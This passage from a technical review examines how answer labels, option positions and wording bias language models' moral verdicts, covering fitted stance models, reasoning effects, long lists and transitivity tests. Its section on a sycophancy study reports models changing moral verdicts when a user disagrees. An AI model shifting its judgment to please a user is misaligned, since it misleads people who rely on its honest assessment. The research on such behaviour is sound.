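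The evidence for verdict attachment is also narrower than for the word and position parts. The yes/no results average over 12 wordings, but each set of eight label prompts uses only one. Equivalent forms often led to opposite verdicts, so an estimate from one wording could change considerably with another.

### Labels that resemble yes and no

If a model favors a word because it means "no", it should also favor a label with a similar meaning. Huang tested this with 13 pairs of labels, ranging from letters, numbers and symbols through marks such as + and − to words for yes and no in several languages. On average, the label pull grew as the labels came closer to real yes/no words.

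Without reasoning, the pull toward "I do not", for example, was 0.60 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.39 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.21 for Sonnet 5. It was 0.55 for GPT-5.4 mini, even though that model's word part in ordinary yes/no questions is close to zero. Luna instead had a pull of 0.29 toward "I do".

The trend also has exceptions among arbitrary labels. Huang describes the pull between 1 and 2 as roughly zero by comparison, but for Sonnet 4.5 it is −0.23. For Opus 5, the pull between A and B was much stronger than the pull between "I do" and "I do not". A label's meaning can therefore strengthen its pull, but some arbitrary labels have a pull for other reasons. This suggests avoiding labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as answer codes in a moral comparison, but it does not identify a neutral substitute.

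### A rating scale for the stance

The biases above are averages over dilemmas, so their size depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose. To account for this, Huang measured each model's stance separately, from ratings instead of verdicts. The model rated how acceptable an action was, for example from 0 to 10, and rated the alternative in a separate prompt. The stance θ is the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. An action rated 7 and an alternative rated 4 would give θ = 0.3. θ is positive when the model gives the higher rating to the course with the better overall consequences, and negative when it gives the higher rating to the course that respects a moral rule.

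Huang averaged θ over 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), which end meant "acceptable", the wording, and whether the model rated the action or the alternative. For a single dilemma, the typical spread across equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Across dilemmas, θ covered at least 1.35 of the 2 points on its scale. The ratings were consistent enough to rank clear cases, but not to separate dilemmas with similar values. Consistent ratings are not necessarily morally sound, and models can disagree sharply. Gemini 3 Flash gave one dilemma based on events in Rwanda a θ of +0.99, while most of the other models were firmly against the action.

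With θ in hand, two further numbers can describe how a change of framing affects the verdict:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The *susceptibility* m is how far the framing shifts the model's tipping point, in units of the rating scale. Negative values mean a shift toward "no" or toward the last position. The *decisiveness* s describes how sharply the verdict changes as θ passes the tipping point, and it is smaller for more decisive models. In log-odds, the stance is θ/s and the bias is m/s.

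For Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the fit for the word part gives m = −0.111 and s = 0.199. On a dilemma with θ = 0, the model would endorse the action with probability 0.36 when "yes" is the endorsing answer and 0.64 when "no" is, so b = −0.27. On a dilemma with θ = 0.6, the probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.97, and b would shrink to −0.05.

A small average bias can therefore mean that a model is robust, or that its verdicts are *saturated*, so close to 0 or 1 that a moderate pull cannot show. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example. Its verdicts on these dilemmas were often extreme, so its near-zero biases are weak evidence of how it would treat a closer case. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is a better test, because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were close to its tipping point. Its word susceptibility was −0.03, but the interval from −0.12 to +0.09 includes values like that of Sonnet 4.6. Even if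 the true value were zero, GPT-5.4 mini's tendency to favor the affirmative verdict could be offsetting a pull toward the word "no".

The decisiveness s reflects more than the temperature setting. In two small open models whose probabilities Huang could read directly, the sampling step behaved as expected at a temperature of about 1, while s was between 0.27 and 0.30. Reasoning roughly halved s, although the sampling did not change.

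If m and s are properties of the model, they should predict its biases on new dilemmas. Huang tested this by recording predictions for Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas before decoding its verdicts:

| Part | Predicted | Observed | Average on the original dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

The predicted averages were close, but the old average was even closer for position. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The test supports the fit as a rough summary of one model's behaviour, but it doesn't yet justify correcting single verdicts.

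### What reasoning changed

Reasoning affected the models differently. The table compares no reasoning with the highest reasoning setting tested for each model. Its last two columns use the labels A and B.

| Model | "Yes or no" contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment | Label pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 | −0.40 → −0.05 |
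| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 | +0.04 → −0.06 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 | −0.32 → +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 | +0.06 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 | −0.08 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.23 | −0.12 → −0.04 |

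Reasoning removed nearly all of Opus 5's bias, including its preference for B. Sonnet 4.5 also improved greatly. Luna's verdict attachment fell by almost half, but its small yes/no contrast did not change, so an ordinary yes/no test would have shown no benefit from reasoning.

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini became more biased in ordinary yes/no questions. Its contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low level, then fell to +0.11 at the high level. In the label tests, the model strongly favored "I do not" and the Chinese word for "no" when it didn't reason. Both biases almost disappeared at the low level, but its preference for the affirmative verdict remained. If the English word "no" behaved similarly, this suggests that reasoning removed a bias toward "no" that had been offsetting the preference for the affirmative verdict. Cancellation between the two biases therefore fits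 GPT-5.4 mini's results better than Luna's.

A model's average bias can fall without the model handling close cases any better. With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's word susceptibility (m) shrank from −0.42 to −0.17, but s also fell, from 0.38 to 0.14, so the ratio m/s hardly changed (−1.11 and −1.21). For a dilemma exactly at the tipping point, the fit implies a word bias of about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. Reasoning seems to have narrowed the range of affected dilemmas but left those in the middle as exposed as before. The fit with reasoning is less reliable because many of the verdicts were saturated.

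The reasoning setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasons. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, so comparing that setting with "off" cannot show the effect of reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven tokens with a budget of 8,000. At its highest setting, it used a median of 656 tokens and its contrast shrank from −0.27 to −0.18, but those answers were collected about two weeks later, and a model's behaviour can change under the same name. In one comparison of matched prompts seven weeks apart, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect fell by about half, while its polarity contrast stayed at −0.273.

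### What the revised version changed

The first version of the paper, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, drew a simpler conclusion in its abstract, that verdict attachment is about zero for every frontier model and that models are not drawn toward rejecting. The evidence came from seven configurations of five models: Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Gemini. With A and B, six of the seven intervals included zero, and the estimate for the exception was −0.02. But the interval for Haiku without reasoning ran from about −0.36 to +0.04, which is too wide to show that verdict attachment was absent.

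The revised version added five models. Three of them (Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5) showed verdict attachment of +0.22 or more with letters when they answered without reasoning. The five original models mostly stayed near zero, so the general claim failed when it was extended to other models. One part of the claim has held up reasonably well. The large verdict attachments are all toward "yes", so they do not explain the lean toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The first version had already found attachment to the affirmative verdict in two small open models, which it did not count as frontier models.

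Other estimates changed even for the same model. Without reasoning, Haiku's position pull with letters was −0.57 in the first version and −0.15 in the revised one. This is another reason not to treat one figure as a fixed property of a model.

The abstract of the revised version highlights Luna's +0.42, but the paper's own supplement shows how much this figure depends on the question. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses the question with one word. Cheung and colleagues had instead rewritten the whole question, so that both versions proposed a positive course of action. Huang repeated the experiment in that style with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Luna, all without reasoning:

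| Measure | Changed verb | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, "yes or no" contrast | −0.74 | −0.94 |
| Sonnet 4.5, "yes or no" contrast | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Luna, word | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with A/B | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with 1/2 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Luna, verdict attachment with +/− | +0.39 | +0.13 |

The two Claude models leaned toward "no" even more strongly. A separate comparison used the original closing questions from Cheung and colleagues and balanced the order of the answer words. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions of a question more often than "yes" to both, by 86 percentage points, and Haiku did so by 58 points. Position alone therefore cannot explain the bias that Cheung and colleagues reported, at least in these two models.

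The rewritten questions nearly reversed the earlier results for Luna. A lean toward "no" appeared in the ordinary yes/no format, while verdict attachment shrank so much that all three intervals included zero. Random variation probably didn't cause this. Luna gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 85.6% of the time when asked again days later, but its average stance barely changed. More likely, "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites for this model, or one of the verbs affects how it uses the key. Huang did not run the rewritten questions on Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini, so their verdict attachment could also depend on the verb.

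## Under what conditions does each bias grow or shrink?

A stronger label or position bias changes more of a model's answers, but a bias of the same strength also changes more answers when the model is nearly undecided between options more often. A new task, a longer list of options or a different answer format can strengthen the bias or make the model undecided more often. Most experiments report only how many answers changed, which does not show whether the bias itself grew.

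### How close the options are

Suppose that A always comes first, as in the usual prompt. The log-odds of choosing x are then c + b when x comes first and c − b when it comes second, where c is the stance and b = λ + π is the pull of the first slot. At temperature 0 the slot decides the choice only if b is larger than c, ignoring their signs. When the model samples its answers, the effect fades gradually, because the logistic curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest at an even split and flattens toward 0 and 1. With b = 1, for example:

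| Stance c | Probability of x, printed first | Probability of x, printed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The pull is the same in every row, but it moves the probability by 46 points at a tie and by only 4 when the stance is strong.

Researchers can set exactly how close two options are when the options are investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two portfolios, labelled A and B. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. A mirrored version of each prompt swapped both the portfolios' letters and their places, so the study compares only slots, meaning a letter and its place combined.

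In 170 of the prompts, A and B were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between them. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, giving its favoured position 58% on average. The share was 87% for Llama 3.1 70B, 96% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost 100% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These percentages are derived from an index that the paper reports. Six of the seven open models leaned toward the first option. Buchanan and Foster also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results. If the lean on identical portfolios persisted in that test, position is a more likely cause than the letter A.

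At the other extreme, one portfolio in each pair had both a higher return and a lower risk. When the researchers averaged the log-odds over the two presentation orders, every model preferred the better portfolio in every pair. Averaging removes the effect of position, so this result shows that the models recognised the better portfolio, but the order could still have changed some answers.

How often position decides a choice depends on how strongly a model responds to content, as well as on how much it favours one slot. With identical portfolios, Gemma 2 9B gave its favoured slot 60%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, so the position effects are roughly 0.4 and 0.3 in log-odds. But Buchanan and Foster estimate that a difference in value equal to one percentage point of return shifts Gemma's log-odds by 0.249 and Llama's by only 0.039. If the position effect stayed constant, it would outweigh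 differences worth less than 2 points of return for Gemma and up to about 8 for Llama.

For Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, the same calculation gives more than 30 points, although the returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%. A constant bias of that size would decide many choices between quite different portfolios. Yet Buchanan and Foster state that the models show this bias only when the portfolios are identical. Either the slot affected more choices than they state, or its effect weakens when the options differ. The second possibility would fit Mazeika and colleagues' suggestion that a repeated "A" is a way to express indifference. It would also mean that a test with identical options overstates how much the slot matters in a close moral comparison.

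Closeness also matters in moral judgments, where the influence studied was a user's disagreement. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 11 models 240 short first-person accounts and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They then added a line in which the user disagreed, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", and compared the result with the same conversation without that line. They estimated how close each case was for a model from how evenly 21 earlier answers from the same model had split.

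Across ten of the models, the effect of the user's opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on the close cases than on those where all 21 answers had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten closest cases and 26 points over the whole set. These sizes do not carry over to label or position bias, because a user's opinion may be a reason to reconsider and a label is not. But the logistic curve does predict this pattern.

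Clear cases can still add substantially to the overall effect because there are often many of them. For the three models that the user's opinion moved most, cases with 21 matching answers contributed about half of the overall effect, since they made up at least 175 of the 240 cases. How often the slot determines the answers to a set of moral dilemmas therefore depends on how many of the dilemmas are close for the model, as well as on λ and π.

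### The task

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran one of the few studies that separate label bias from position bias across several tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same choice when two texts swap places, then changed only the labels, only the order, or both. In four of their benchmarks, the model judges which of two replies is better. The other three (GPQA, ARC-Challenge and TinyMMLU) consist of exam questions with four options.

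The table gives the consistency of the model's choices in percent. All results after training include reasoning before the answer.

| Benchmark | Untrained, no reasoning: both changed | Untrained, with reasoning: both changed | Trained: both changed | Trained: labels only | Trained: order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 | 68.2 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 | 48.5 | 58.3 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
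| PreferenceBench | 22.6 | 61.3 | 87.2 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| RewardBench | 31.5 | 76.2 | 82.7 | 87.5 | 82.0 |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 53.9 | 57.2 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 | 74.3 | 81.9 | 83.8 | 80.5 |

ARC-Challenge's 95.6% consistency and JudgeBench's 79.0% are not directly comparable because the two figures measure different things. For judging, consistency is the share of pairs in which the model makes the same choice both times. For exam questions, it is the share of arrangements that lead to the model's most common choice. When labels and order change together, a model that always picked the same slot would score 0% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

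Comparing labels with order is fairer within each row. On six of the seven benchmarks, changing the order disturbed the trained model's choices more than changing the labels did. The gap was widest on JudgeBench, which asks which of two replies is objectively more correct. The model was right only about 56% of the time, so it must have found many pairs close, and even a moderate bias could have decided them. But the pairs were the same for both changes, so closeness cannot explain the gap between 79.0% and 45.5%, and the trained model's position bias was stronger than its label bias on this benchmark.

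The 58.3% on JudgeBench for the joint change is less reliable. With two options, accuracy should equal the share of pairs judged correctly both times plus half the share judged inconsistently. Eleven of the trained model's 12 judging results fit this rule within rounding, but this one is off by about four points, perhaps because of unusable answers.

PreferenceBench is an exception to the general pattern, because each separate change disturbed far more choices than the joint change did. The two biases may have offset each other under the joint change, or the model may have handled the unusual order of the labels poorly. Because the training rewarded consistency only under the joint change, it may also have weakened one bias more than the other. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues made the separate changes only after training, so the last two columns describe what remained then, not the biases that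 Llama 3.1 8B normally has.

A change can lower accuracy even when the model's choices stay highly consistent. On ARC-Challenge, the model's choices were more consistent when only the labels changed than when both labels and positions changed, but its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy with only the labels changed was 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

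The results from before training show only the combined effect of label and position, but they differ sharply between tasks. The spread of recall across slots (RStd) was 22 to 39 points on the judging tasks and 2.5 to 5.6 on the exam questions. A model that always picked the same slot would score 50 points with two options and 43 with four, so the number of options probably explains little of this gap. Judging may leave more room for bias because both replies can be acceptable, whereas an exam question has one correct answer, which the model may know. Moral comparisons are more like judging in this respect, so if this explanation is right, exam questions may be a poor guide to the strength of selection bias in moral research.

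### The length of the list

On very long lists, several models strongly favour early options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 160 numbered candidates with one correct answer, which appeared equally often in each part of the list. The tasks included finding the passage that helps to answer a question (HotpotQA) and choosing a diagnosis based on a medical record (MIMIC). The table shows which parts of the list the models chose from on MIMIC with 160 options. An unbiased model would choose from each fifth of the list about 20% of the time.

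| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

When a list is numbered from 1, a preference for low numbers looks the same as a preference for early positions. Lin and colleagues reversed the numbers, so that a list of 160 candidates began with 160 and ended with 1. A model that favoured low numbers would then choose from the end of the list. On HotpotQA, MIMIC and a task of sorting scientific papers, the models still favoured early candidates.

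If λ is the pull toward low numbers and π the pull toward early places, ordinary numbering measures π + λ and reversed numbering measures π − λ. Both can favour early options only if π is greater than |λ|, so the experiment shows that position had the stronger effect, but not that the numbers had none. Half the difference between the two results would give λ. Reversing the numbers is also less likely to confuse a model than shuffling them randomly, because they stay in a regular order, although a list that counts down is still unusual.

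The preference for early options grew stronger in longer lists, but this could happen even if the effect of each step down the list stayed the same, because small disadvantages add up over many steps. If all the options are equally good and each step lowers an option's log-odds by 0.03, the first option in a list of five would receive 21% of the choices, which is hard to distinguish from an even 20%. In a list of 160, the first fifth of the options would receive 62%.

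Longer lists also make the choice harder, which gives any label or position bias more influence. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, increasing the number of options from five to 160 lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The log-probability of the correct answer also fell relative to that of the strongest wrong option. Prompt length alone had much less effect. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text instead of more options, Llama's accuracy rose by about 1 point on average on HotpotQA and fell by 6.5 points on MIMIC.

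In another experiment, they kept the wrong candidates fixed and inserted the correct one at different points in the list. The later the correct candidate appeared, the less often the model chose it over the wrong one it otherwise preferred. Under ordinary numbering, a later position also has a higher number, so this experiment alone compares slots (position and number together). Combined with the reversed numbering, it suggests that position can make the model pass over a correct candidate it would have recognised nearer the top.

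Adding an option can also change the choice for reasons unrelated to position. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Although they balanced the order of the portfolios, the odds between the original two shifted, sometimes by a lot. They suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes this shift. But across their 12 models, the index of bias on identical portfolios and the index of the added option's effect have a correlation of only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, was among the models least biased on identical portfolios but most affected by the third portfolio. A model's preference between two moral options may therefore not carry over to a longer list, even if the researcher balances labels and positions.

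### The form of the answer

What counts as position depends on the answer format. Huang and Zhang used three formats for their moral accounts. In *open restatement*, the model writes a free reply and ends it with a fixed line, such as "FINAL: wrong", and they vary which of the two possible lines the prompt mentions first. In the *yes/no* format, they vary the order of the two answer words. In *forced choice*, the prompt lists the two verdicts under letters, and they cross the order of the verdicts with the assignment of the letters. Only forced choice separates label from position. A model could favour the first lettered verdict without favouring the first word in "yes or no".

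Position bias can reverse direction when the answer format changes. In Huang's experiments without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the last answer word in yes/no questions (−0.13), but toward the first label when plus and minus signs stood for the verdicts (+0.13). Claude Opus 5 went from −0.09 with words to +0.09 with the letters A and B. Because Huang balanced the labels and their meanings, a preference for a particular symbol cannot explain the change. The biases are small, however, and differences in wording may have contributed to the reversal. Sonnet 4.6's two figures average to zero, which would hide the position bias it showed in both formats.

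A bias can also depend on what the model has already written. In Huang and Zhang's study, the models answered in their own words before they saw the yes/no question. Without pressure from the user, no model's shares of "yes" and "no" answers differed by more than 6.6 percentage points, averaged over both phrasings and both orders. The corresponding figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Huang's yes/no questions was 40 points toward "no", also without reasoning. Writing an answer first may make the model more likely to repeat its verdict. But the accounts in Huang and Zhang's study were also clearer than Huang's dilemmas, and a bias has little effect on the answers when cases are clear.

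The small lean grew when the user disagreed. Sonnet 4.6's balance shifted by 26 points toward "no" when the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict. Some of this larger lean may have already existed, hidden by verdicts that were too firm to change. The format also affected how the models ranked. When the user disputed an answer without giving an opinion, rankings of the models by how often they changed their verdict correlated at only 0.30 to 0.63 between formats.

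Reasoning before answering reduced selection bias in the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, as it did for most of Huang's models. On PreferenceBench, the model kept its choice in 22.6% of pairs without reasoning and 61.3% with it. Consistency also rose on the other six benchmarks. These figures compare only slots, so they do not show whether reasoning weakened the label bias, the position bias or both. On Lin and colleagues' long lists, reasoning made the same model more accurate but left its preference for early options largely unchanged.

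## Can label and position bias create cycles in moral rankings?

Suppose a model judges lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than cheating, and cheating worse than lying. No ranking fits these verdicts, because whichever wrong we rank as worst, the model has judged another one worse. The verdicts form a preference cycle, which violates *transitivity*, the rule that if x is at least as bad as y, and y is at least as bad as z, then x is at least as bad as z. If a model compares every pair and its verdicts are transitive, we can number the wrongs so that one has a higher number than another exactly when the model judges it worse. No such numbering exists when the verdicts contain a cycle.

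For this reason, Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as a minimum condition for saying that a model weighs moral values against each other. A traditional argument also links cycles to irrationality. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little for each of three swaps and end up with their original option and less money.

A cycle in a model's answers may not reflect a cycle in its preferences. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a 1959 remark by Davidson and Marschak that one can always interpret a cycle as indifference among the three options, although they expected that this would make indifference appear almost everywhere. Slot bias can also produce cycles in the answers of a model that has a consistent ranking or no preferences at all.

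### Cycles without any preferences

A model that always chooses the first slot, regardless of the text, can produce a cycle by chance if a coin flip decides the order of each pair. Three options form three pairs, so the coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes. In two of them, the model's choices form a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x, or the reverse), so the probability of a cycle is 1/4.

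Seven options contain 35 triples, so the same model would produce 35 × 1/4 = 8.75 cyclic triples on average. It would almost never appear to have a ranking, because only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible sets of choices over the 21 pairs (0.24%) are free of cycles.

If the researcher instead builds the pairs from a fixed list and always prints the earlier item first, the top item wins all six of its comparisons, the second wins five, and so on. The answers contain no cycles, but the ranking only copies the researcher's list. Printing every pair in the opposite order reverses the ranking exactly, again without cycles.

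### Cycles from a consistent ranking

A weaker slot bias can create a cycle even when the underlying preferences contain none. Suppose a model assigns three wrongs the values x = 0, y = 0.75 and z = 1.5, where a higher value means a worse wrong. The log-odds of choosing the wrong in the first slot are its value minus the other wrong's value, plus 1. The table shows the probabilities when each pair is in alphabetical order and when every pair is reversed.

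| Choice | Difference in value | Listed order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | −0.75 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| y over z | −0.75 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| x over z | −1.50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the listed order, the model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The pull of 1 overturns the two differences of 0.75 but not the difference of 1.5. In the reversed order, the slot favours the worse wrong each time, so the model gives its true ranking of z, y, x. The averages also give this ranking.

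The cycle appears only if the pull is between 0.75 and 1.5. With a weaker pull, the listed order gives the true ranking. With a stronger pull, the slot determines the choice in all three pairs, and the model appears to rank x worst, then y, then z, the reverse of its real view. Increasing the bias can therefore remove cycles, so passing a transitivity test does not show that slot bias is small.

### What averaging the two orders preserves

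Averaging the two orders recovers the true ranking in this example, and it will do so whenever the pull is symmetric, meaning that the first slot adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever of the two options occupies it. Let c be the stance on a pair and b the slot pull. With σ as the logistic function, the averaged probability of choosing x is

p̄ = ½[σ(c + b) + σ(c − b)].

Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), we can replace σ(c − b) with 1 − σ(b − c), which gives

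p̄ − ½ = ½[σ(c + b) − σ(b − c)].

σ is strictly increasing, so the right-hand side is positive exactly when c + b > b − c, which means c > 0. The average therefore favours x if and only if the stance does. This holds even if the pull differs between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

Under this condition, averaging over order therefore cannot turn a real cycle into a ranking. If the stances themselves favor x over y, y over z and z over x, the three averages will favor the same options.

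The condition fails if the slot helps one option more than the other. If the pull is b₁ when x comes first and b₂ when y comes first, the average favours x only if the stance c is greater than (b₂ − b₁)/2. With a stance of 0.2 toward x and pulls of 0.4 and 1.2, the threshold is 0.4 and the averaged probability of choosing x is 0.46, so the average favours y even though the model prefers x. Averaging log-odds instead gives −0.2, which also favours y.

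Single answers at temperature 0 cause a different problem, because any pair decided by the slot becomes a tie. Each option wins once, and the average is exactly 0.5. In the example, x would tie with y, y would tie with z, and z would beat x in both orders. These results are still compatible with the true ranking, but they are not transitive if a researcher treats each tie as equality.

### Seven moral principles, five models

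Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity with violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation was a one-sentence vignette that people had previously rated for wrongness. The researchers arranged the vignettes into six levels of severity, with one violation of each principle at each level. The physical-care violations range from a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler, at the mildest level, to a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, at the most severe.

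Seven principles give 21 pairs per level. The researchers asked each model about every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 first-token probabilities (five models × six levels × two orders).

They compared each set with three models of transitive choice:

- The *weak utility model* requires a single ranking in which the model chooses the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 0.5 for every pair.
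- The *high certainty model* raises that minimum to 0.9.
- The *general random utility model* allows a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random before each choice.

The mixture model also limits cycles. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so the probabilities of the three choices cannot sum to more than 2. If each probability is 0.6, the sum is 1.8, so a mixture of rankings can explain the choices even though no single ranking can. With seven options, further conditions apply, and the researchers checked them all by testing whether some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities.

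| Model | Single ranking (of 12 sets) | Single ranking, all pairs at 0.9 or more | Mixture of rankings | Levels with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

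A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mixture fitted 13. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of 30 cases, where each case is one model at one severity level. In eight cases, a single ranking fitted in one order but not the other.

The 24 failures were mostly mild. Counted from the published table, 15 of these sets contain only one cyclic triple and none contains more than five, whereas a model that always chose the first slot in randomly ordered pairs would average 8.75. When seven options contain only one cyclic triple, reversing a single verdict restores a ranking, so one close pair on the wrong side of 0.5 can make a set fail.

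The test for people was also more lenient. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the human study on which this one is based, and all 28 participants satisfied the weak utility model. With people's repeated answers, a statistical test allows for small departures that chance could explain. With first-token probabilities, a value of 0.499 on the wrong pair counts as a violation. Comparing 28 of 28 with 36 of 60 therefore exaggerates the difference between people and models.

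*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) had earlier tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with choice experiments designed for people. The moral study is more informative about slot bias because it reports the result for each order separately.

### Rankings that turn upside down

Some sets that passed are more worrying than those that failed. In Grok's fourth level, both orders gave a ranking without cycles, but 18 of the 21 pairwise rankings reversed when the vignettes swapped places. The table adds three similar cases and one stable one. The rankings run from worst to least bad, and the last column is counted from the published rankings.

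| Model and level | Original order | Swapped order | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4 | physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty | emotional care, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity | 18 |
| Grok, 1 | liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty | loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty | 20 |
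| Llama 4, 5 | sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty | loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity | 20 |
| Gemini, 5 | physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty | loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, 4 | physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty | the same | 0 |

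When a pair reverses, the model has chosen the same slot both times, so the slot decided 18 to 20 of the 21 pairs in the first four rows. If the researchers built their pairs from a fixed list, these rankings may largely copy the order of that list, like the rankings of the imaginary model that always chose the first slot.

Grok's first level is the clearest example of choices that were highly certain and free of cycles but still showed slot bias. In the swapped order, it passed all three tests, with every pair decided at a probability of 0.9 or more. It was the only one of Grok's 12 sets to meet the high certainty standard. In the other order, all but one of its verdicts reversed.

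Some cycles may still come from content. At the second level, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a single cycle in both orders, among authority, emotional care and loyalty. The vignettes describe a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying that he would never buy an American product. The published table lists the three principles in the same sequence each time. If that sequence gives the direction of the cycle, all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and a symmetric pull toward one slot cannot explain them.

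The study's design cannot show whether the slot effects came from the label or the position, because "Situation 1" was on the first line in both vignette orders. (The paper's names for the two presentations, "1 vs. 2" and "2 vs. 1", refer to the vignettes.) Completing the crossed design would take two more prompts per pair, with "Situation 2" on the first line and the vignettes in each order. This would double the number of prompts from 1,260 to 2,520.

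### Did averaging create a ranking or uncover one?

Wasson and colleagues also averaged the 12 probabilities that each model gave for a pair of principles, one for each combination of severity level and order. The averages of four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the mixture model. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. The researchers call this shared ranking an "aggregation artifact" because averaging created it and the separate sets did not contain it.

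Their tables contradict part of this claim. They state that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate rankings, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave at level 4, in both orders. The averaged rankings of DeepSeek and Grok each differ from one of that model's separate rankings only in the order of two neighbours.

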